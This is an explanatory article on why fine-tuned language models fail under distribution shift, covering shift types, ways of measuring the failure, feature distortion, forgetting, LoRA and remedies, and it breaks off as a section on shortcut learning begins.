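# Why fine-tuned language models fail on data unlike their training data

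## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and how a failure is measured

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained language model to suit it to a task or style. A company might fine-tune a general model to sort customer reviews or answer questions about its own software. The fine-tuned model usually does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. It often does worse on examples from other sources, and sometimes no better than chance. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned a model with 30 billion weights on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Over three training runs, the model scored an average of 96.1% on new problems from the collection it was trained on, 86.0% on a second collection, and 49.7% on a third, where guessing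 would score 50%.

### Ways of teaching a model a task

A language model starts as a network of random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through the network and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word-piece that comes next. A base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning under discussion. It may come straight from pretraining, or it may already have been trained to follow instructions.

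In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies pairs of an input x and a target answer y. Training raises p(y | x), the probability the model gives to the target, by lowering the average of −log p(y | x) over the pairs. Every word of the target counts towards that average, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

RL fine-tuning (fine-tuning by reinforcement learning) needs inputs and a way of scoring answers, but no target text. The model samples its own answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, often with a penalty for moving far from the base model. For a sum with a known result, a short program can check the final number and return 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The model may write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers, but this score does not depend on how that reasoning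 is worded.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which numbers training can change, and it works with both SFT and RL fine-tuning, which differ in what they reward. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA in place of W. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

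A developer can also leave all the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, adds a few worked examples before the new case.

"Few-shot" can also describe fine-tuning, in which the developer uses a small number of examples, typically 16 to 128, to change the model's weights. Boglioni and colleagues did this with training sets of 32, 64 or 128 examples, and the scores above come from the sets of 128. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, reserve "few-shot models" for models given examples in the prompt. Two papers can therefore both report few-shot results when only one of them changed the model's weights.

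### What shifts when a distribution shifts

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs and correct answers. Researchers usually test a trained model on examples held back from the sample, so the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fine-tuned on and the data it is given afterwards. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs in a stated way.

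Whether data is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the fine-tuning data, not on everything the model has processed. Tweets are OOD for a model fine-tuned on hotel reviews, even if its pretraining data included many tweets.

One can split the joint distribution in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Each kind of shift changes one factor and holds its partner fixed.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not P(y | x), the right answer for a given input. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a translation system that learned mostly from news articles and then has to translate social media comments. The comments are more informal, but a good translation of any given sentence is still the same. A model that had learned the right answer for every possible input would still perform well.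 Real models learn from a finite sample, and what they learned may not hold for kinds of input that were rare in it.

**Label shift** changes P(y), how common each answer is, while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a program sorts a firm's mail into complaints and other messages, and a product recall raises complaints from 10% of the mail to 60%. Complaints are worded as before, but the best guess about a given message changes. If some wording is three times as common in complaints as in other mail, a message with that wording has a 25% chance of being a complaint before the recall and an 82% chance after it. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives a remedy that needs no new labels. The method takes the pattern of errors a classifier made on old data, counts how often the classifier gives each answer on new data, and solves for the new proportions.

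**Concept shift** changes P(y | x) itself, so that the same text now calls for a different answer. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, offer the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Slang does the same over time: *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions negative words that speakers take up as positive ones. (Hupkes and colleagues call this kind "label shift", so a reader who moves between papers has to look at the formula and not the name.)

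Concept shift, unlike covariate shift, can give one input contradictory answers in the training and test data. Hupkes and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what would count as good generalisation. They get around this by adding the missing context to the input. Once the text reads "mascara review: it doesn't run", the right answer no longer depends on where the text came from, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. This works only where someone knows the context and can write it down. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with the remaining cases, where a model cannot detect what changed from the text. Michel gives the example of a slur that members of the group it targets have reclaimed. Even human annotators can struggle to judge a remark containing it without knowing who made the remark.

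### Shifts that language models meet in use

Real shifts rarely change only one factor, and people who run language models tend to describe them by cause. The most familiar cause is a new domain. "Domain" has no exact definition, but it broadly means a body of text with its own topics or style, such as fiction, telephone calls or medical notes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying shifts in real applications, treats all data as a weighted mixture of domains. The test data may come from a domain that had no weight in training, as when a sentiment classifier is tested on reviews by people who wrote none of its training reviews. Or the test data may come from the same domains as the training data, but in different proportions.

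The wording of instructions can also shift. A model fine-tuned with "Classify the sentiment of this review" in front of every example may do worse when a user types "Did the guest like the hotel?", even though the review and the right answer are the same.

Test cases may also be harder or longer than the training cases. In *SIMSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such differences for models that write and repair computer code. They removed about 3% of the fine-tuning data at a time, chosen by length (such as the longest programs), by syntax (such as every program that contains an "else") or by what the program does, and then tested the models on the kind they had removed. Scores fell by as much as 90% in some of the length and syntax tests, although pretraining had included similar programs. The largest model, Code Llama, has 13 billion weights and dates from 2023,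 so the size of the falls is out of date. The method is still useful because researchers know exactly what was missing from the fine-tuning data.

Some distribution shifts arise without anyone designing them, because prompts change over time and differ between users. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied prompts that people typed into OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. In a sample they read by hand, early prompts were casual and exploratory, while later ones were longer and specified the answer's format. Heavy users repeatedly reused the same template, while light users asked about a wide range of topics. Seegmiller and Preum measured such differences with MAUVE, an index of how far two collections of text overlap, where 1 means complete overlap. Pairs of random samples from all the English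 prompts scored 0.96 on average, compared with 0.54 for prompts from different periods and 0.61 for prompts from different user groups.

### An invented example: the review classifier

The following figures are invented. A firm fine-tunes a model on hotel reviews to tell positive from negative. It scores 95% on new hotel reviews and 70% on tweets about hotels. At launch, 90% of the texts it receives are reviews and 10% are tweets, so its overall accuracy is

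0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%

A year later the proportions have reversed:

0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 70 = 72.5%

The model's overall accuracy has fallen by 20 points because people now send it more tweets. Its weights have not changed, and it was just as bad at tweets on the first day, when few people sent any. Someone who watched only the overall figure might wrongly conclude that the model had decayed.

How bad a score of 70% is depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the firm runs two more tests on the same tweets. The base model, given an instruction and no examples, scores 78%. A copy of the base model fine-tuned on labelled tweets instead of reviews scores 88%.

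| Yardstick | Subtraction | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD gap | 95 − 70 | 25 points | How far the score on reviews overstates the score on tweets |
| Negative transfer | 78 − 70 | 8 points | What fine-tuning on reviews cost on tweets |
| Shortfall against a model trained on the target data | 88 − 70 | 18 points | What training on tweets would have gained |

The OOD gap is a model's in-distribution (ID) score minus its out-of-distribution (OOD) score. It matters to anyone who has tested a model on reviews and wants to know what to expect on tweets. Negative transfer occurs when a fine-tuned model scores below its own base model on some data. Negative transfer on tweets gives the firm a reason to send them to the base model immediately. The firm can use the shortfall to estimate what it might gain by paying people to label tweets.

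These figures can support different conclusions. If the base model had scored 60% on tweets, the gap would still be 25 points, but fine-tuning on reviews would have raised the score on tweets by ten points. If the model trained on tweets had also scored only 70%, there would be no shortfall, and the whole gap would reflect how much harder tweets are to classify, perhaps because they are short and sarcastic.

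Calderon and colleagues express this last point as an equation. The gap equals the shortfall plus the difference between the two models' scores when each is tested on the kind of data it was trained on. In the example those scores are 95 and 88, so 25 = 18 + 7, and 7 of the 25 points don't measure how well the classifier handles new data. An easier test can mislead in the other direction. In one of their illustrations, a model scores 70 on data like its training data and 85 on new data, yet it still falls 5 points short of the 90 that a model trained on the new data would have scored.

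They then measured both quantities over more than 14,000 shifts between domains in seven language tasks. For their fine-tuned models, the difference in home scores explained between 75% and 96% of the variation in the gap in five of the seven tasks. It explained at most 60% of the variation in the shortfall in any task, and under 15% in most. Some of the link with the gap is built in, because the score on the source data is used to calculate both the gap and the difference in home scores. But the shortfall also shares a term with the difference in home scores, and its link is much weaker. A large gap on a test set built to be hard is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a model transfers badly.

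RoBERTa-large still transferred poorly on one task, identifying the opinion expressed about each feature of a product. It averaged 73.3 when tested in its training domain and 49.4 in other domains. These averages use every domain for both training and testing, so differences in difficulty cancel out and the 24-point drop is a failure to transfer. On question answering, the same model lost 0.3 points. All the fine-tuned models in this work had fewer than a billion weights, so these figures also describe an earlier generation of models.

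Shortfalls are reported less often than gaps because measuring them requires labelled data from the target, which a developer facing a new domain usually lacks. Seegmiller and Preum used answers from OpenAI's models as training targets instead. They fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one period or user group, and compared each one with a copy trained on data from the same period or group as the test prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged which answer was better. When the periods differed, the shifted models lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. When the user groups differed, they lost about 87% and won about 2%.

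Those two results seem inconsistent with the overlap scores, which showed slightly smaller differences in prompts between user groups than between periods. The set-up may partly explain this. In the time test, the comparison copy had trained on all months up to the test month, so the two copies had trained on much of the same material, whereas the user-group test kept the two sources apart. The loss rate also measures how often an answer was worse, not how much worse it was, and the judge was itself a language model. The figures are therefore good evidence that the source of the prompts matters, but weak evidence about the size of the harm.

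The other two measures also have weaknesses. A base model's zero-shot score depends on the wording of the instruction, and a careless prompt can lower the score enough to hide negative transfer. Small test sets also add noise. With 500 tweets, each score in the invented example has a standard error of up to two points, which is not negligible compared with a difference of eight points.

### From the size of a failure to its cause

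Even an accurate shortfall leaves open why the model fell short. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in a model's average error into parts that call for different repairs. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. Let S be a distribution over inputs that are common in both, and write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the average error on input x when the right answers follow P or Q. Then

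error on Q − error on P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S means an average over inputs drawn from S, and likewise for P and Q. The neighbouring terms cancel, so the sum is exact.

The first bracket grows when the new data contain more of the inputs that the model already found hard. For the review classifier, these might be sarcastic remarks, which also occur in hotel reviews but less often. Giving such reviews more weight in training may be enough. The second bracket compares the model's performance on similar inputs from the old and new data, so it measures concept shift, in which the same words have a different right answer. The firm cannot fix that with old data and needs new labels or more context in the input. The third bracket covers inputs that were rare or absent in training, such as strings of hashtags, and the remedy is to collect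 examples of them.

To find S, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and treat the inputs it cannot confidently classify as shared. They tried the method on census tables and satellite photographs. It could plausibly be applied to text, but an analyst would have to choose which features of the text to compare, and different choices can divide the same loss differently.

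### Four views of why fine-tuned models fail

Researchers have offered four accounts of these failures. The first is that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset distorts features that the base model learned in pretraining and that would have worked on the new data. If so, negative transfer should be common, and gentler changes to the weights should reduce it. The second is that many different rules fit the training examples equally well, and nothing in the examples shows which rule the developer wanted. Some of these rules are shortcuts (features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general). Gentler training would then help little, and runs that look identical on ID data could perform differently on OOD data. The third account, which is compatible with either of the first two, is that a task is better taught in the prompt than in the weights. It depends on whether prompting still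 works better when both methods get the same model and the same examples. The fourth is that these failures mostly reflect weak base models and will fade as pretraining improves, whichever method a developer uses. Each account can be right about some cases, but they imply different choices for the firm with the review classifier, which could change how it trains, collect different examples, stop fine-tuning, or wait for a better base model.

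## The view that fine-tuning damages what pretraining learned

In the invented example, fine-tuning on hotel reviews lowered the base model's score on tweets from 78% to 70%. One explanation is that the base model already had features that worked on tweets, and fine-tuning damaged them. A feature here is a quantity that the network computes from its input, such as how warm or hostile a sentence sounds, and the last layer combines the features into an answer. Pretraining draws on far more kinds of text than any fine-tuning set, so its features should work in many domains, but training on a narrow sample changes them to fit that sample.

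Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) formalized this idea in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Their theory concerns a small linear network and their experiments used image models, so applying their findings to language models requires further argument.

### Why training changes some features and leaves others alone

The network in the theory has two layers. The first is a matrix B, which turns an input x into a short list of features, Bx. The second, called the head, is a list of weights v used to sum the features into the output vᵀBx. Pretraining supplies B. The head is added for the new task and starts at random values or at zero.

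For one training example with input x and right answer y, the squared error is (vᵀBx − y)². Its gradient with respect to B is

2(vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this matrix from B. If another input u is at right angles to x, then xᵀu = 0, so multiplying the update by u gives zero and the step leaves Bu unchanged. With many training examples, Bu stays unchanged for any u at right angles to all the training inputs. Training therefore changes the features only in directions that the training inputs span.

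The head has no such limit, because the same v serves every input. During training, v and B change together until the pair fits the training inputs. By then the head suits the altered features, while inputs in other directions still produce the old ones. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting error:

√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

Here k is the number of features, w is the true rule from inputs to outputs, and σ measures how much the new inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The factor c is above zero when every pretrained feature responds partly to directions absent from the training inputs. φ measures how far the starting head is from the right one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. Fine-tuning is sure to do harm when the features are good (small ε) and the starting head is far from the right one (large φ).

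The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. A lower learning rate (the size of each training step) does not avoid it either, because the proof already assumes infinitely small steps.

The alternative is linear probing, which keeps B fixed and trains only the head. Probing has no OOD error in this model if the features are perfect, but when they are imperfect, it fits the training distribution less well than full fine-tuning, which can adjust them. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head first, then fine-tuning the whole model.

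### A worked example

A simple example is a model with two inputs and one feature, whose output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found b = (1, 1), so the feature equals the true output, x₁ + x₂. The head, v, starts at 0.2. The only training point is x = (1, 0), with target 1.

Probing moves v to 1. The model then gives the correct output for the training point and for x = (0, 1), which was not in the training data.

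Full fine-tuning lowers (vb₁ − 1)² by changing v and b₁ together. The gradient is 2(vb₁ − 1)b₁ for v and 2(vb₁ − 1)v for b₁, and it is zero for b₂, which the training point does not involve. With very small steps, v² and b₁² therefore grow at the same rate, and their difference keeps its starting value:

v² − b₁² = 0.04 − 1 = −0.96

Training stops when vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.26. The model fits the training point perfectly, but on x = (0, 1) its output is vb₂ = 0.79, which is 21% too low. Stopping earlier would make this error larger, because v climbs towards 0.79 during training. Adjusting v after fine-tuning could not fit both points, because the correct v is 0.79 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1).

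If fine-tuning starts from the probed head, the error on the training point is already zero, so the weights don't change and both answers stay correct.

### Ten shifted test sets for image models

Kumar and colleagues then compared the three methods on real image classifiers. They trained on six datasets, chose the training settings by in-distribution accuracy alone, and tested on ten shifted datasets. For example, they trained one model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings. They trained another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe.

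| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the shift was small because their creators had closely followed the original collection method. Three of probing's eight wins account for about seven-eighths of the net difference between the two methods' averages. In the other five, its lead was between 2.5 and 5.9 points.

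Kumar and colleagues also tried using the OOD scores to decide when to stop training. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing under the same rule. When they started from a network with poorer features, full fine-tuning did better than probing on the shifted data, 71% to 66%, as expected from the theory.

On a set of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The ID features moved farther, as predicted. But in the linear theory, features in directions missing from the fine-tuning data do not move at all, and here the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID features. Starting from a probed head cut both distances to about a twentieth. The experiments therefore support the remedy more strongly than the exact mechanism.

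### Forgetting and fixed answer formats in language models

Most work on language models has measured a related effect called forgetting, a form of negative transfer in which fine-tuning makes a model worse at tasks other than the one in the fine-tuning data. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) describes the ideal as lowering the loss on both the new task and general data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowers only the loss on the new task, often because the developer has no access to the pretraining data.

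The losses can be large. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular downloads specialised in mathematics or programming, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutrients in a meal. Scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points. The mathematics models rose from 11.3% to 56.0% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, but fell from 71.3% to 52.7% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "use only lowercase letters".

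Users of the nutrition models would notice such a loss. Fine-tuning reduced the share of messages unrelated to food that Qwen3-8B recognised as such from 99.6% to 10.7%. A fine-tuned nutrition model might answer "Hello, world!" with a quantity of carbohydrate. When the meal description was not in English, the three models replied in the user's language 77.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards.

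Much of this damage looks like a habit of answering in one format. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, call this format specialisation. They fine-tuned mT5, a model with 13 billion weights, on a small NLI dataset in which every answer is "True" or "False". After 300 training steps, it answered "True" or "False" to 90% of trivia questions, each given with one worked example in the prompt. Its trivia score fell from 17.6% to 0.15%, and its translation and summarisation scores fell to zero. On another NLI dataset with the same answer format, its score rose from 46% to 73%.

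To find out when the model learns the format, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the format was all it could learn. At the first step, the cosine between the gradients from the shuffled data and the real data was nearly 1. After 400 steps it had dropped to about 0.2, showing that the model learned the format of the answers before their content.

Their remedy, ProMoT, has two stages. The developer first trains a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input, while keeping the model's weights fixed, then freezes the prompt and fine-tunes the model with it attached. For other tasks, the developer removes the prompt, which also removes most of the learned format. The resulting model scored 92.8% on the NLI task, compared with 92.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and its trivia score stayed at 17.6%. Using ProMoT to train on English-to-French translation also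 raised the English-to-German score from 4.0 to 15.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The method resembles probing before fine-tuning, since both train a small component first to reduce the initial large mismatch before the main weights change.

If a model can learn the content of NLI and keep its other skills, then learning that content does not require losing them. This weakens the case that fine-tuning destroyed the underlying features. But mT5 dates from 2020, and format does not explain everything. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar effect mainly when models trained to classify had to generate text, and a weaker effect in other cases.

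*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports results that format alone does not explain well. After SFT on a small set of worked mathematics solutions, Llama3-8B-Instruct did worse in all 14 subject areas of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Performance fell by 12.0% in engineering and 0.1% in business, although the questions have the same form in both. This is only suggestive evidence of deeper damage, because engineering questions may need longer calculations, which a newly learned style of reasoning could disrupt.

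### LoRA against full fine-tuning

If the damage comes from moving the weights too far, a developer can limit how far they move. In LoRA, the rank (the width of the two thin matrices) limits how many independent directions the change in each weight matrix can have, but not how large the change is in those directions.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414, compared with 0.509 for LoRA at rank 64. But LoRA at that rank solved only 42% of the programming problems, while full fine-tuning solved 50%. At rank 256, LoRA also solved 50% and still forgot less.

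In mathematics, LoRA had almost no advantage. LoRA at rank 256 ended at 0.567 on the tests of forgetting and full fine-tuning at 0.559, and full fine-tuning had a slightly better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues also found that the changes full fine-tuning makes to the weight matrices have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow, which may explain why LoRA learned less at low rank.

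These results are about other tasks. Hajipour and colleagues' tests with removed programs are closer to the hotel classifier's problem because the task stayed the same. They ran those tests with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The table shows the results for writing code from a description. Each figure is the model's share of exactly correct programs, as a percentage of its share when no programs were removed.

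| Missing from the fine-tuning data | CodeT5, full | CodeT5, LoRA | CodeT5+, full | CodeT5+, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs of certain middle lengths | 53.9 | 66.9 | 49.7 | 70.9 |
| The shortest or longest programs | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 26.1 |
| Programs with a certain language element | 16.5 | 34.8 | 48.0 | 69.0 |
| Programs of a certain function | 31.9 | 51.4 | 39.7 | 55.7 |

When nothing was missing from the fine-tuning data, CodeT5 got 22.15% of programs exactly right with full fine-tuning and 21.65% with LoRA. LoRA therefore did better on the missing kinds without making the model much weaker. LoRA also led in every comparison on a second task, repairing faulty code, though often by less.

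Restoring half of the removed programs, about 1.5% of the fine-tuning data, could matter more than the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA. In the language-element test, it raised the score of fully fine-tuned CodeT5 (220 million weights) from 16.5 to 93.9, far above the 34.8 that LoRA reached without those programs. It raised fully fine-tuned CodeT5+ (770 million weights) only to 67.2, slightly below LoRA without them. Hajipour and colleagues trained the much larger Code Llama only with LoRA because full fine-tuning required too much compute, so their comparison doesn't cover models of that size.

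Later measurements do not show a general advantage for LoRA. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small model from 2018, on several tasks one after another. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%.

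Two papers on newer models found no benefit from LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports about equal forgetting with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and suggests that models that can already translate need only a small change for the task. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 forgot more with LoRA, the reverse of the usual result. After training on the larger of two training sets, the model lost an average of 6.0 points on five unrelated benchmarks with LoRA and 4.7 with full fine-tuning. It also learned less of the medical material with LoRA.

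LoRA's settings may explain some of this disagreement. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. A comparison at one learning rate can therefore favour either method by accident.

### Smaller training steps

Choosing the learning rate carefully may prevent much of the forgetting without LoRA. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to select software tools. Developers usually keep the settings that score best on the new task. Compared with these settings, a lower learning rate and a smaller batch (the number of examples used in each training step) reduced the score on that task by only 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points on a set of earlier skills. With Llama-3.1-8B, Joshi and colleagues found SFT settings that matched the gain from RL fine-tuning with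 almost no forgetting. This result is relevant to the idea that RL does well because it stays close to the base model.

This fits the prediction that gentler changes do less damage, but it doesn't support the cause Kumar proposes, because in the linear model the harm remains however small the steps are. If the learning rate greatly affects the damage even when gains are nearly equal, there must be another cause, perhaps that large steps disturb weights the new task doesn't need to change.

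A lower learning rate does not always reduce the damage. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B-Base on worked reasoning for one pass, at the higher of two learning rates, raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 44.3% and lowered its IFEval score from 64.2% to 54.3%. At a fifth of that rate, the AIME score rose only to 28.7%, and the IFEval score fell further, to 40.5%. A second pass brought AIME to 39.0% but left IFEval at 41.6%. Distance from the base model is therefore a poor guide to damage in this case. The lightly trained model may have picked up a new style of answer before it could use that style well, but these scores alone cannot confirm this.

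### Averaging, penalties and earlier data

A developer can also repair a model after training by averaging its weights with the old ones:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_base + α · θ_tuned

where α lies between 0 and 1. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with an image model that can already classify pictures without further training. Kumar and colleagues cite it as a way to ease the same trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

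The worked example shows how averaging can help. Averaging the weights of the probed model (v = 1, b₁ = 1) and the fully fine-tuned one gives v = 0.90 and b₁ = 1.13. The output is then 1.01 on the training point and 0.90 on (0, 1), so averaging halves the OOD error but introduces a training error of about 1%. Averaging needs an old model that already does the task fairly well. Using the original head of 0.2 instead of the probed one would lower the output on (0, 1) to 0.50.

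A penalty on drift works during training. The developer adds a term such as

λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,base)²

to the loss, where Fᵢ is an estimate of how much weight i matters to the model's earlier abilities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies this idea to the matrices that LoRA adds. Its method, LaLoRA, estimates importance from the curvature of the loss: a weight matters if a small change to it would raise the loss sharply.

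A penalty's effect depends on which weights it protects. In the worked example, penalising changes to b₁ alone leads to v = 1 and b₁ = 1, which is right everywhere. A weak penalty that also ties v to its arbitrary starting value leads to v ≈ 0.76, which is slightly worse than using no penalty. In Kumar's tests on animal pictures, probing before fine-tuning beat explicit penalties. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA reduced forgetting more than weight decay did, but weight decay usually pulls weights towards zero rather than towards the base model.

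The remaining remedy is to mix earlier data into the fine-tuning set, so that training also keeps the loss on that data low. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on data far from the pretraining data, such as mathematics, causes the most forgetting and benefits the most from this mixing. The added data can also reduce overfitting, which lowers the loss on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

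Developers who fine-tune someone else's model seldom have its pretraining data. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* used English web text as a substitute, in a half-and-half mixture. With the smaller training set, this reduced the loss on unrelated benchmarks by about half a point. With more training data, the benefit shrank, while the model learned less of the medical material. Text written by the model itself may be a better substitute. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless examples written by the model being trained preserves its abilities, and cites evidence that training on another model's outputs can damage them.

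Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the original model alongside the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model drafts an answer, and the original model reads the draft and writes the final reply, so every query needs both models. Together they scored 53.8% on AIME 2024, close to the fine-tuned model's 56.0%, and 69.8% on IFEval, close to the original model's 71.3%.

These experiments do not show how the remedies rank, because none compares them all on one language model at equal gains on the new task. For the firm with the review classifier, weight averaging is the easiest to try, since it needs no new training and the firm can check scores on both reviews and tweets as it varies α. Mixing in data takes more work, because the firm must find or generate text that represents the abilities it wants to keep.

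### The missing random head

The main objection to applying Kumar's account to language models is that current ones usually need no new head. A model fine-tuned to answer "positive" or "negative" gives one of those words a high probability, using the output layer it has had since pretraining. If the base model can already do the task from an instruction, that layer starts close to a good solution. Then φ in Kumar's bound is small, and the bound no longer guarantees any harm.

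In the worked example, if the head starts at 0.9 instead of 0.2, full fine-tuning ends at v ≈ 0.95, and the output on (0, 1) is 5% too low instead of 21%. Kumar and colleagues also note that with a perfect starting head, fine-tuning need not raise the OOD error.

So the cause is absent in some language models and weaker in others. It is still present when developers add a new classification layer, as they usually do with models such as BERT and RoBERTa. It may also be partly present when a developer picks arbitrary labels, such as "A" for complaints and "B" for other mail, because nothing in pretraining links those letters to those categories.

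Fine-tuning can still do damage when the model has no new head. The mT5 model that answered trivia questions with "True" had none, and neither did the Qwen and Llama models that forgot earlier skills. But a firm that only wants to classify reviews doesn't need its model to translate. The results of Hajipour and colleagues are more relevant to such a firm, because the task stayed the same and LoRA still did better than full fine-tuning, even though the models wrote code through their existing output layers.

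Those results have a second possible explanation. Fine-tuning on programs that never contain a certain element teaches the model to give that element a low probability, and LoRA may teach this less thoroughly. Consistent with this, Hajipour and colleagues found that the LoRA models produced the missing elements more often. A model can acquire this bias without any damage to its internal representation of the element.

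### What would still count as distortion

To establish distortion in models without a randomly initialized head, researchers would need to show that the base model's features supported correct answers on the new data and that fine-tuning made those features unusable. Negative transfer on the same task is partial evidence, provided that the base model was given a sensible instruction and the scoring accepts correct answers in any format. A large OOD gap is not enough, because the new data may be harder for every model.

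Researchers can locate the damage with probes, which are new linear classifiers trained on a frozen model's features. They can train one on the base model's features and one on the fine-tuned copy's, using labelled tweets. If the first probe works well and the second badly, fine-tuning has removed information or made it harder to read. If both work equally well, the information survived, and the failure comes from how the later layers use it. Kumar's linear model is closer to the second case. In the worked example b₂ never changes, so a head refitted on (0, 1) is right on that input but wrong on (1, 0).

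The firm can run a cheaper test with the labels it already has. It trains a linear classifier on the base model's features using only hotel reviews, then tests it on tweets. If the classifier scores well above the fine-tuned model's 70%, damage to the features is a plausible cause, and the gentler methods are worth trying. If it also scores about 70%, protecting the features will not be enough, and the firm should look at what the model could not learn from the reviews.

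## The view that the training data do not pin down the task

Even if fine-tuning left every pretrained feature intact, the hotel reviews might not determine which features the classifier should use. Suppose unhappy guests tend to write long reviews and happy guests short ones. A rule that labels long reviews negative would get most of the training examples right, and so would a rule based on what the guests wrote. Tweets are all short, so the length rule would label nearly all of them positive. On this view, training did fit the examples, as the developer asked, but more than one rule fit them.

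The SFT loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives to the training answers, so two rules that give the same probabilities on every training input have equal losses, however much they differ on other inputs. Which rule the model learns then depends on the base model, the random numbers used in training and the optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions before others (its inductive bias). A held-out test set from the same source does little to show which rule the model learned, because the two rules rarely disagree on it, though they may disagree often on a test set from a different distribution.

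### A shortcut that is right 98% of the time

NLI researchers call the first sentence of a problem the premise and the second the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. The following training set of 10,000 problems is invented. "High overlap" means that nearly all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise.

| | Entailment | No entailment |
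|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 4,900 | 100 |
| Low overlap | 100 | 4,900 |

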